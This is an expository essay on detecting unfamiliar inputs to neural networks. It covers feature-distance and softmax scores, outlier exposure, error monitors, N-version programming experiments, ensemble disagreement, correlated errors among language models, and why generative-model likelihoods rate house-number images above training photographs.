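Feature distance fixes one fault of Chow's rule. An airplane with a muzzle reading of 12 would have a squared distance of 64, so the detector would flag it, just as it would flag the 20-gram coin. But neither feature records wings, because no cat or dog has them and training gave the network no reason to represent them. Similarly, the radar receiver's readings at Thule didn't include which pulse an echo belonged to.

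### Dogs that look like cats

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a better formula won't fix this. Softmax and energy scores measure how sure the classifier is about which of its labels applies, and a feature distance measures how unusual the input's features are. Neither establishes whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. The answers to these different questions often agree, which is why the scores work at all, but they can differ.

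In their simplest demonstration, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly classified about 95 percent of new images from those classes. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost exactly with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could presumably tell cats from trucks by their fur or four legs, so it never had to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. A smaller network trained only on automobiles and trucks classified the dogs as trucks, with about as much confidence as it had for real trucks.

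Those are toy networks, and the classes make failure likely, so the results on ImageNet are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks, including some pretrained on much larger datasets, on three sets of unfamiliar images. ImageNet-OOD contains objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes, Textures contains surfaces, and iNaturalist contains living species. The largest softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5 percent, meaning that about two thirds of the unfamiliar images were accepted as familiar. Three other scores computed from the logits, including energy, also averaged over 60 percent. On ImageNet-OOD, the rate for the softmax score ranged widely between networks, from 77 percent with a 50-layer ResNet to 56 percent with the largest network.

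Some of these failures come from familiar images that are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and the network spreads its probability among them. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 0.6. The networks also made the opposite error and were as confident on the striped surfaces in Textures as on ImageNet itself. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows both errors in a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing.

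Li and colleagues found the same thing with text. They used BART, a language model trained on the MultiNLI dataset to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, with 96 percent accuracy. They tested it on sentence pairs from image captions and from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. Depending on the score used, the detector accepted 95 to 96 percent of the caption pairs and 83 to 88 percent of the Wikipedia pairs. A score that carried no information would accept 95 percent. But the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and BART may well have classified many of them correctly. Whether it was a mistake to accept them depends on what the detector is for.

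### A test with the answers supplied

To find out how much of the failure came from the features themselves, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier given features from both familiar and unfamiliar images, labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. Working detectors don't have this information. They then tested the oracle on further images from the same two collections and treated its remaining error as unavoidable for any detector using those features. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's AUROC stayed below 0.95 even for the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on an internet-scale collection, so the remaining error was over 5 percent.

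Real detectors did worse than the oracle, partly because they had no way to identify the relevant features. When Li and colleagues chose the 32 to 256 directions in feature space that worked best for a particular out-of-distribution dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those directions did not carry over to other datasets. With one network, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

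"Irreducible", their word for the error that remains, is a little strong, since the oracle can draw only flat boundaries and a curved one might do better. The oracle's score also looks too good because the oracle was fitted on half of an unfamiliar collection and tested on the other half. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) found that a detector fitted this way had mostly learned to recognise that particular collection. They compared its performance on the other half with its performance on a collection not used in fitting. For a linear fit to the features of ImageNet networks, the AUROC was 0.989 in the first test and 0.917 in the second. On CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, it dropped from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 reached by a score that used no unfamiliar images.

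So the gap between the oracle and a working detector overstates what better detection could recover. This doesn't count much in the detectors' favor, because it also means that a detector fitted to examples of unfamiliar inputs may be fitted to little else. Lee and Kang, however, found no such inflation when they used a benchmark's validation collection to choose only one constant, which is the usual practice.

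Balachandran (2026), working independently of Li and colleagues, accidentally found another source of poor scores. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes the two sets of findings as complementary. On a collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The benchmark counted memos as unfamiliar, but the network had been trained on memos and the detector's own data included them, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. Some apparent failures of detection are therefore mistakes in the test. But in 19 corrected settings, no ordinary detector matched a reader trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which scored between 0.87 and 1.00. Lee and Kang's warning probably applies to that reader as well.

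### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

If nothing in a network's training requires it to learn about airplanes, engineers can add airplanes to the training data. In outlier exposure, they add a second collection of images, the outliers, and train the network to be unsure about them by giving every class the same probability, which is 10 percent when there are ten classes. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the labelled images plus α times the loss on the outliers, where α sets how much the outliers count.

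Li and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, with α at 0.5, to one trained normally. Outlier exposure improved detection for most collections of new classes, though not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by over 10 percent on images with covariate shift, such as noisy or blurred pictures of the familiar classes. The network had learned to assign low confidence to odd-looking images, even those of familiar classes, such as a cat in a snowstorm. This is a serious drawback if users would rather have a correct answer about the cat than a warning.

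Adding an "anything else" class has a similar weakness, because the network learns that class only from the examples people include and may miss inputs unlike them. Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The third class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

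A version that takes less work uses a network that matches pictures with text. Engineers give the network a list of names for other things and flag any picture that matches those names better than the names of the known classes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested a method that draws its list from WordNet, a database of English words. The list improved the FPR@95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but worsened it by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. The method chose almost the same words in both cases, and they did little to distinguish digits from other things.

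Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how much a perfect list would help. They collected 655 photographs from ImageNet's own validation set that show none of its thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, but was labelled "electric ray". Without a list, the best network of this kind wrongly accepted 72 percent of the photographs. A list of about twenty near relatives of each known class, written by a language model, lowered the figure to 51 percent. A list naming the 522 things actually in the photographs lowered it to 6 percent. The network could evidently represent the barb well enough to tell it from a ray, but it had not been given the fish's name, and nobody can be sure of supplying the right names before the photographs arrive.

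### Noticing what is missing

Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis to explain why scores based on logits work as often as they do. It holds that the scores mostly measure the absence of familiar features, and only slightly the presence of new ones. A picture of a blank wall has neither ears nor a muzzle, so both logits in the cat-and-dog example would be near zero, the energy would be high, and the detector would flag the picture without responding to any feature of the wall itself.

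The hypothesis predicts two kinds of mistake. A dog half hidden behind a sofa shows fewer familiar features, so the detector may flag it as something new. A photograph of a dog beside an unknown animal will probably pass as familiar, because the other animal doesn't remove any of the dog's features. The second mistake could be dangerous on a road, where a strange object will often share the frame with ordinary cars.

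*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) examines the hypothesis for anomaly detection more generally. It concludes that methods relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies that consist of new ones, and recommends adding features that can represent them. As with the barb, this is difficult to do in advance because features have to come from some set of training examples, though a very large set may supply features for a great many things.

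### What broad pretraining adds

The best reply to Li and colleagues is that their cat-and-dog classifier has learned only to separate its own classes, while many current systems start from a network already trained on an enormous and varied dataset. Such a network may well have features for wings.

In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) fitted two detectors to the features that unmodified pretrained networks produced for familiar inputs, without using class labels. One was a Mahalanobis distance, and the other used a small additional network to measure how the features are spread locally. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar one, the second detector had an AUROC of 0.943, close to the results for networks that others had retrained with labels.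 Across 59 combinations of network and task, stronger networks generally gave better detection, and the choice between the two detectors mattered less.

Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes usually helps. They also report that, in a comparison of 54 networks, detection on ImageNet-OOD improved sharply for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. Those networks had therefore already learned about the supposedly new classes. This is a good way to improve a product, because a network trained on more of the world leaves less of it out. As an answer to Smith, however, it only adds the missing things to the model, like adding the moon. Li and colleagues also argue that combining features with logits, or measuring uncertainty about the network's parameters, doesn't remove the underlying problem, and that generative models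 have other limitations.

Results on current benchmarks depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar images differ from the training images. In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), a combined detector on three ImageNet networks had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95 for images very different from ImageNet, but between 0.78 and 0.81 for similar ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues found an even wider range with a single strong network, EVA02-L. Choosing the best of 21 detectors for each collection, they measured an FPR@95 of 1.2 percent on plants from iNaturalist, 16.9 percent on NINCO (which people had checked by hand for stray ImageNet classes), and 65 percent on their own 655 photographs. None of the eight classifiers they tested had an FPR@95 below 64.4 percent on those photographs.

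Their photographs are unusually hard, since the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled them, and a working system would probably meet easier ones too. They also show that "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous. They come from the same source as the rest of ImageNet, so they are in-distribution in the usual statistical sense, even though no ImageNet label applies to them. The plants come from a different source, and may differ from ImageNet in lighting, framing or camera as well as in subject. A detector can score well by picking up those differences without detecting that the subject is new. Li and colleagues concede that the user ultimately decides what "out-of-distribution" means, and if so, a detector cannot determine by itself which differences matter.

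### Looking for errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose to stop looking for novelty. They are concerned with runtime monitors, which discard unsafe predictions while a system is working, and they argue that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it discards the wrong ones. They call an input "out-of-model-scope" when the classifier gets it wrong. ("Model" here means the trained classifier.)

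The coin machine shows how the two targets differ. A novelty detector should flag a worn 8-gram coin because it is unfamiliar, but an error monitor should not flag it if the machine still identifies it correctly. If the scale misreads an ordinary coin and the machine misidentifies it, the error monitor should flag it, but the novelty detector need not. Both should flag a foreign coin.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), an ideal monitor outputs 1 when the classifier's answer, f(x), differs from the true answer, Ω(x), and 0 when they agree. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing aircraft by camera, also distinguishes novelty from errors, calling novelty detection "at best, a rough proxy" for a system's errors.

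This is an improvement for engineering. It settles what to do with BART's caption pairs, because accepting a pair is right whenever BART labels it correctly. It also removes the incentive to make a network assign low confidence to its correct answers about blurred cats. Nobody has to decide how different an input must be before it counts as coming from another source.

Using it to reply to Smith, though, means conceding his point about the gap between a program's model and the world. The new target is defined by what is true in the world, through Ω, which no detector can access while the system is running. A monitor still has to work from features and logits, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that many novelty detectors can also serve as error monitors. The airplane with a 99.6 percent probability of being a dog would get past all three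 scores, whether they were used to detect novelty or errors.

There is also a limit to how good an error monitor can be. Suppose a cat-and-dog classifier is shown only cats and dogs. If a monitor flagged every wrong answer and no right ones, reversing the flagged answers would produce a perfect classifier, so the monitor would need whatever information the classifier was missing. Monitoring is easier with a thousand classes, because the monitor can detect a wrong answer without identifying the right one, but it still needs some information that the classifier lacks or does not use.

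In practice, Ω is a set of labels that people wrote, and engineers test a monitor against those labels. The result is therefore again relative to a description, as in Smith's factoring example, where 1 and 14 met the specification. The Denison barb was labeled "electric ray" until Rozumnyi and colleagues checked it. Under the old labels, a classifier that called the fish an electric ray would have counted as correct, and if a monitor had rejected that answer, the rejection would have counted as a false alarm.

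## Twenty-seven programs and ensembles of networks

A second classifier could supply the extra information that an error monitor needs. If two teams build their programs separately, both should be right about familiar inputs, but they may well make different mistakes about strange ones. A disagreement would then be a warning, and nobody would have to list the strange inputs in advance.

Software engineers had this idea before machine learning researchers did. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs run side by side. If there are three or more, the system can use the majority's output. If there are only two and they disagree, the system can't determine which is wrong, so it has to default to a safe action. In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red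 whenever the outputs differed.

The method looks very powerful in theory. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

### The experiment of 1986

In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified missile defence system. The program takes up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checks them against fifteen geometrical conditions, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the faults that the programs shared.

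Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a twenty-eighth program, which had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs, most of which were intermediate results, differed from the reference.

The programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures in a million. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

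P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × Σᵢ pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured failure rates, this predicts 127 joint failures in a million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

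About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. For example, the specification asks whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can test this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if the other two are on the same side of it and 180 degrees if they are on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Four others mistakenly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding can make the two comparisons give different results in borderline cases.

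The shared faults turned up at both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or classroom. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". This suggests that the difficulty of the problem itself caused much of the correlation, since people who have never met can make the same easy mistake.

### The dispute over multi-version software

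Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. They said that the programmers were students working without a rigorous process, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

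Knight and Leveson answered each point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The students had done their own testing, and the 200 cases only checked that a program was fit to enter the experiment. The specification was short because it left out how to solve the problem, whereas UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and so made the programs more alike. The UCLA group had reached different results by counting identical faults, without testing whether failures were independent. Such a count can't establish independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics collected the same kind of data as Knight and Leveson from 20 new programs, and it also rejected independence.

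The most serious objection is probably that the experiment used students, though this applies equally to the critics' experiments. One of Knight and Leveson's participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's program failed on some of the same inputs as one written by a novice at the other university. This is only one case, but it doesn't suggest that experience makes people's mistakes independent.

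They did not conclude that the method was useless. In their data, a majority vote among three programs reduced the average failure rate from 700 in a million to about 40 in a million. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have reduced it to about 1 in a million, so someone who assumed independence would have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about forty.

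Testing cannot easily supply the missing assurance. American regulators interpret the requirement for critical aircraft systems as at most one failure in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that at such low failure rates, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, and that the other arguments for this assumption are too weak to make it an axiom.

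The most important fact about the experiment for Smith's argument is that Knight and Leveson deliberately had all 27 programs and the reference program implement the same specification. If that specification had left out the moon, every program would have left it out too, and they could have voted unanimously to launch. This would not have counted as a failure in the experiment, because the reference program would have given the same output. Even with the description of the world held fixed and the specification carefully debugged beforehand, the programs failed together ten times as often as predicted.

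*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models that write and test code. It used the original specification, five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a predicted 115.

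The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. For points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has radius 1, but the circle through all three has radius about 5. Programs written by different companies' language models, in different programming languages, made this mistake and failed on exactly the same inputs.

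Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and the other two programs in a trio can outvote it. The shared mistake is harder to remove, and the worst trio still failed 419 times.

### Splitting uncertainty into noise and disagreement

Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the machine learning version, deep ensembles, in 2017. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) describes how engineers train several networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights and receiving the examples in a different random order. The ensemble's answer is the average of the networks' probabilities.

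The hope is that training forces the networks to agree about familiar inputs but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. To measure how much they differ, one starts with entropy, the uncertainty in a set of probabilities:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one label has a probability of 1, and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. If p̄ is the average of the networks' probabilities, then

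H(p̄) = average of H(p) over the networks + I

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the uncertainty in the individual networks' predictions, which researchers usually interpret as noise in the labels, as when a photograph is too blurred for anyone to identify. The remainder, I, is the disagreement between the networks. It is called mutual information because it measures how much information a label drawn from a randomly chosen network would give about which network it came from.

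Suppose one network gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 for each, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.53 bits of disagreement. If both networks gave 0.5 for each, the total would still be 1 bit, but the disagreement would be zero. Chow's rule for rejecting characters would treat these two inputs identically, but an ensemble can distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which the networks have learned different things.

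Now suppose both networks give "cat" 0.1 and "dog" 0.9. The total uncertainty is 0.47 bits, all of it label noise, and the disagreement is zero. The calculation is the same whether the picture shows a dog, a cat or an airplane. If both networks have learned to recognise dogs by their long muzzles, both may call the airplane a dog, and the disagreement between them will not reveal the mistake.

### Ensembles when the inputs change

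In an early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested ensembles against several other ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data. They distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. As the distortion increased, every method became less accurate, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to how often it was right. Ensembles deteriorated least on the larger image collections, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Adjusting a single network's confidence to fit familiar data worked well on similar data but failed under strong distortion.

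These were mostly covariate shifts, in which the old labels still apply. Results were less encouraging for entirely new kinds of input. When Ovadia and colleagues gave images that were not digits to networks trained on handwritten digits, most of the methods assigned high confidence to their answers.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement explained the ensembles' success. They measured it by the variance of the networks' probabilities, which splits the total uncertainty in a similar way. Networks disagreed more on shifted images, but each network was also less sure of its own answer. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, disagreement was almost the same. Measuring disagreement therefore added little information beyond a single network's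 uncertainty.

They also found that one larger network could provide the same benefits. On CIFAR-10, a single wide network performed as well as an ensemble of four smaller ones, and both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Combining different network designs did not make ensembles more robust than their accuracy on familiar images would predict.

Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling a network's width did not help under strong distortion, which seems to contradict the finding by Abe and colleagues. The results may differ because Abe and colleagues chose larger networks that matched the ensemble's performance, though they accept that such a network is not always easy to train. An ensemble is still a dependable way to improve a classifier. But the shifted images that Abe and colleagues used all belonged to familiar classes, so their result does not show how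 ensembles respond to an image from an unfamiliar class, such as an airplane.

Li and colleagues, who gave the cat-and-dog example, argue that disagreement is the wrong quantity to measure in that case too. Disagreement reflects doubt about which network fits the training data, and this doubt shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, no doubt about the network's weights would remain, so the networks would agree on every input, including pictures of airplanes, which would still be unfamiliar.

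They demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They took the features from a trained network and fitted only the last layer, keeping a range of plausible weights instead of the single set that ordinary training keeps. As the training data increased, the range narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, until it was close to that of a single classifier. Collecting more data of the same kind could therefore weaken a detector.

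The argument is strongest for a single layer on fixed features, where enough familiar data can determine every weight. It is weaker for whole networks. Two networks could agree about every cat and dog and still differ about airplanes, because the training data doesn't determine how they should respond to one. Whether they do differ depends on whether separately trained networks tend to learn the same things.

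### The same mistakes from different companies

Language models are a good test of this, because competing companies build them with different designs and partly different data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 of them. On one collection of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. On another collection, mostly with ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

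Language models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. The more accurate two models were, the more often their errors also coincided, even if different companies had made them. If this trend continues, then as models improve, checking one against another will become less useful for catching the errors that remain.

Newer measurements show the same pattern. Language models that answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which models were right.

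Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on mathematics problems that required a written answer. All 67 models failed together on 5.2 percent of the problems. A calculation based on how often each pair of models failed together underestimated this rate, predicting 2.3 percent.

The 5.2 percent is only 17 problems, though, and 67 wrong answers need not be identical, so a detector based on disagreement might still have flagged some of those problems. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the correlation in all these tests. If the key is wrong, language models that give the right answer will be counted as making the same error, and this will happen most often to the most accurate models.

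When the answers are numbers, the loss from correlation is easy to calculate. If the errors of N estimates all have the same spread, and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small language models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and by the same formula an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7.

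*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' language models on 568 questions, which makes three forecasts equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, three people's forecasts would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones.

Choosing language models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judge whether a claim is true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which they accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between those errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

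p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two networks are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong together 9.8 percent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent, and only complete independence would reduce it to 4 percent. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 language models, using simple classifiers that read the networks' internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the share of false claims that both members accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the two members mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

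Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave both language models two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. But if both accept only the false one, the check finds nothing, because each model is consistent and the two agree. When they trained a detector to find false claims that both models had accepted, its AUROC was 0.82 on the kinds of claims it had trained on but at most 0.66 on new kinds, so the detector was itself less reliable out of distribution.

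### Different sensors and different knowledge

The networks in a deep ensemble differ in their random starting points, and language models from different companies differ in design and training. None of these differences guarantees that one member has information the others lack. If ten networks had been trained on readings from the radar receiver at Thule, and the moon's echo appeared in those readings with a delay that a missile could also produce, all ten would have received the same misleading number, and nothing in that number would have made their outputs differ.

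Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers try to make component failures independent by looking for single causes that could disable several components at once, then changing the design to remove those causes or make them less likely. For a warning system, that means adding a second source of evidence that probably won't fail for the same reasons as the first. A sensor that detects the heat of rocket engines would have its own weaknesses, but a delayed radar echo would not trigger it. In 1979, when simulated attack data reached the live display at NORAD, the other warning systems showed no launches.

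The officers who dismissed the moonrise alarm had this kind of independence, because they knew from outside the radar system that Khrushchev was in New York. That fact would have counted equally against an alarm caused by a meteor or a faulty circuit, and nobody had given it to them in order to catch moon echoes.

Independent evidence therefore answers Smith better than an ensemble does, because designers can add a second sensor without thinking of the moon. They still have to judge that no single cause will affect both sensors, and that judgement is part of their model of the world. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a critical system built in triplicate.

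## House numbers rated more likely than the training photographs

Many systems have no second sensor, so a detector must rely on the input alone. The natural statistical approach is to fit a probability density to the training inputs and refuse to answer when a new input's density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994. A density is probability per unit of length, area or volume. For example, if the density of coin weights near 5 grams is 0.4 per gram, about 0.4 percent of coins fall in a 0.01-gram interval around that weight.

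The approach seems to avoid two faults of the earlier detectors. Chow's rule assigned the 20-gram coin to a known class because the probabilities of the known classes had to add up to 1. A density doesn't have this constraint, and at 20 grams, 24 standard deviations from the nearest genuine coin, it is about 10¹²⁵ times lower than at 8 grams, so any sensible threshold would reject the coin. The cat-and-dog classifier missed the airplane because nothing in its training required it to represent wings. A density for whole images depends on every pixel, including those that show the wings.

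### The result for Glow

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on generative models, networks that learn the distribution of their training images and can usually produce new ones. Their main example was Glow, a normalizing flow. It uses reversible steps to turn an image into a list of numbers that should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve. Because the steps are reversible, Glow can compute an exact density for any image by multiplying the density of the list by a factor for how much the steps stretch or squeeze the space around that image.

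Nalisnick et al. trained Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and then measured the density it assigned to images of street-view house numbers from SVHN. They also trained it on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits. The results are in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

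| Training images | Measured on the training images | On new images of the same kind | On unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Glow gave the house numbers a higher density than the photographs it had trained on. The gap between house numbers and new photographs was 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in each image. A typical house number therefore had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical new photograph, so a rule that rejects low densities would reject photographs first.

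The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and with Glow trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet. It persisted throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging five separately trained networks made almost no difference, which is further evidence that ensemble members can share a mistake. A Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate anything like a house number, even though it assigns house numbers such high likelihoods.

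### Why plain images score well

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to the spread of pixel values. The house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same average at each pixel, but the house numbers vary less around it, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, in the paper's phrase. Moving an image's pixels toward mid-grey raised its density, and images of one constant colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

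The same effect can occur in one dimension. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The log density of a reading x under the familiar curve is −0.919 − x²/2. This averages −1.42 for familiar readings and −1.04 for unfamiliar ones, so the unfamiliar readings score higher even though the density is exactly right for the familiar ones.

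Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average into two terms. If p is the fitted density and q the source of the inputs, then

average log p = −KL(q, p) − H(q)

KL(q, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly p describes q and is zero only when they match. H(q) is the entropy of q, or how varied its inputs are. In the example, the familiar source has a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 1.42, while the narrow source has a divergence of 0.32 and an entropy of 0.73. A detector should respond to the divergence, but here the difference in entropy outweighs the difference in divergence.

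The networks also seem to learn the wrong things about images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, along with transformations that are not specific to the training images.

### Subtracting what any picture would score

If plain images get high densities from any network, one remedy is to compare each image's density with a general measure of its complexity. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) does this with an estimate that can come from an ordinary image compressor.

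At the rates in the table, Glow needs about 10,600 bits for a typical new photograph and 7,300 for a house number. Suppose a compressor needs 14,000 bits for the photograph and 8,000 for the house number (both figures are invented). Glow then uses 3,400 fewer bits than the compressor on the photograph but only 700 fewer on the house number, so the photograph now counts as more familiar.

This amounts to a likelihood ratio, the density under one description divided by the density under another. Other versions replace the compressor with a second generative model trained on perturbed copies of the familiar images or on a large general collection. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that a likelihood ratio is the best possible test between two fully specified sources, but that result applies here only if the second description fits the outliers. A compressor is a reasonable stand-in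 if the outliers are ordinary pictures of some other kind, but perhaps a poor one otherwise.

### Typical and likely are different

Another proposal, typicality, starts from the fact that Glow never generates the images it rates most likely. The same thing happens with points whose 1,000 coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest at the origin, but a point's squared distance from the origin is a sum of 1,000 squares, each averaging 1, so it averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45. The distance is therefore about 31.6, and about 95 percent of points lie between 30.2 and 33.0 from the origin. The density at the origin is about e⁵⁰⁰ times higher than at a typical point, but the region near the origin has so little volume that samples essentially never land there.

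*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed flagging inputs whose density is too low or too high. The test averages the negative log densities of a batch of images and compares the result with the average for the training images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten. It flagged about 1 percent of CIFAR-10 batches.

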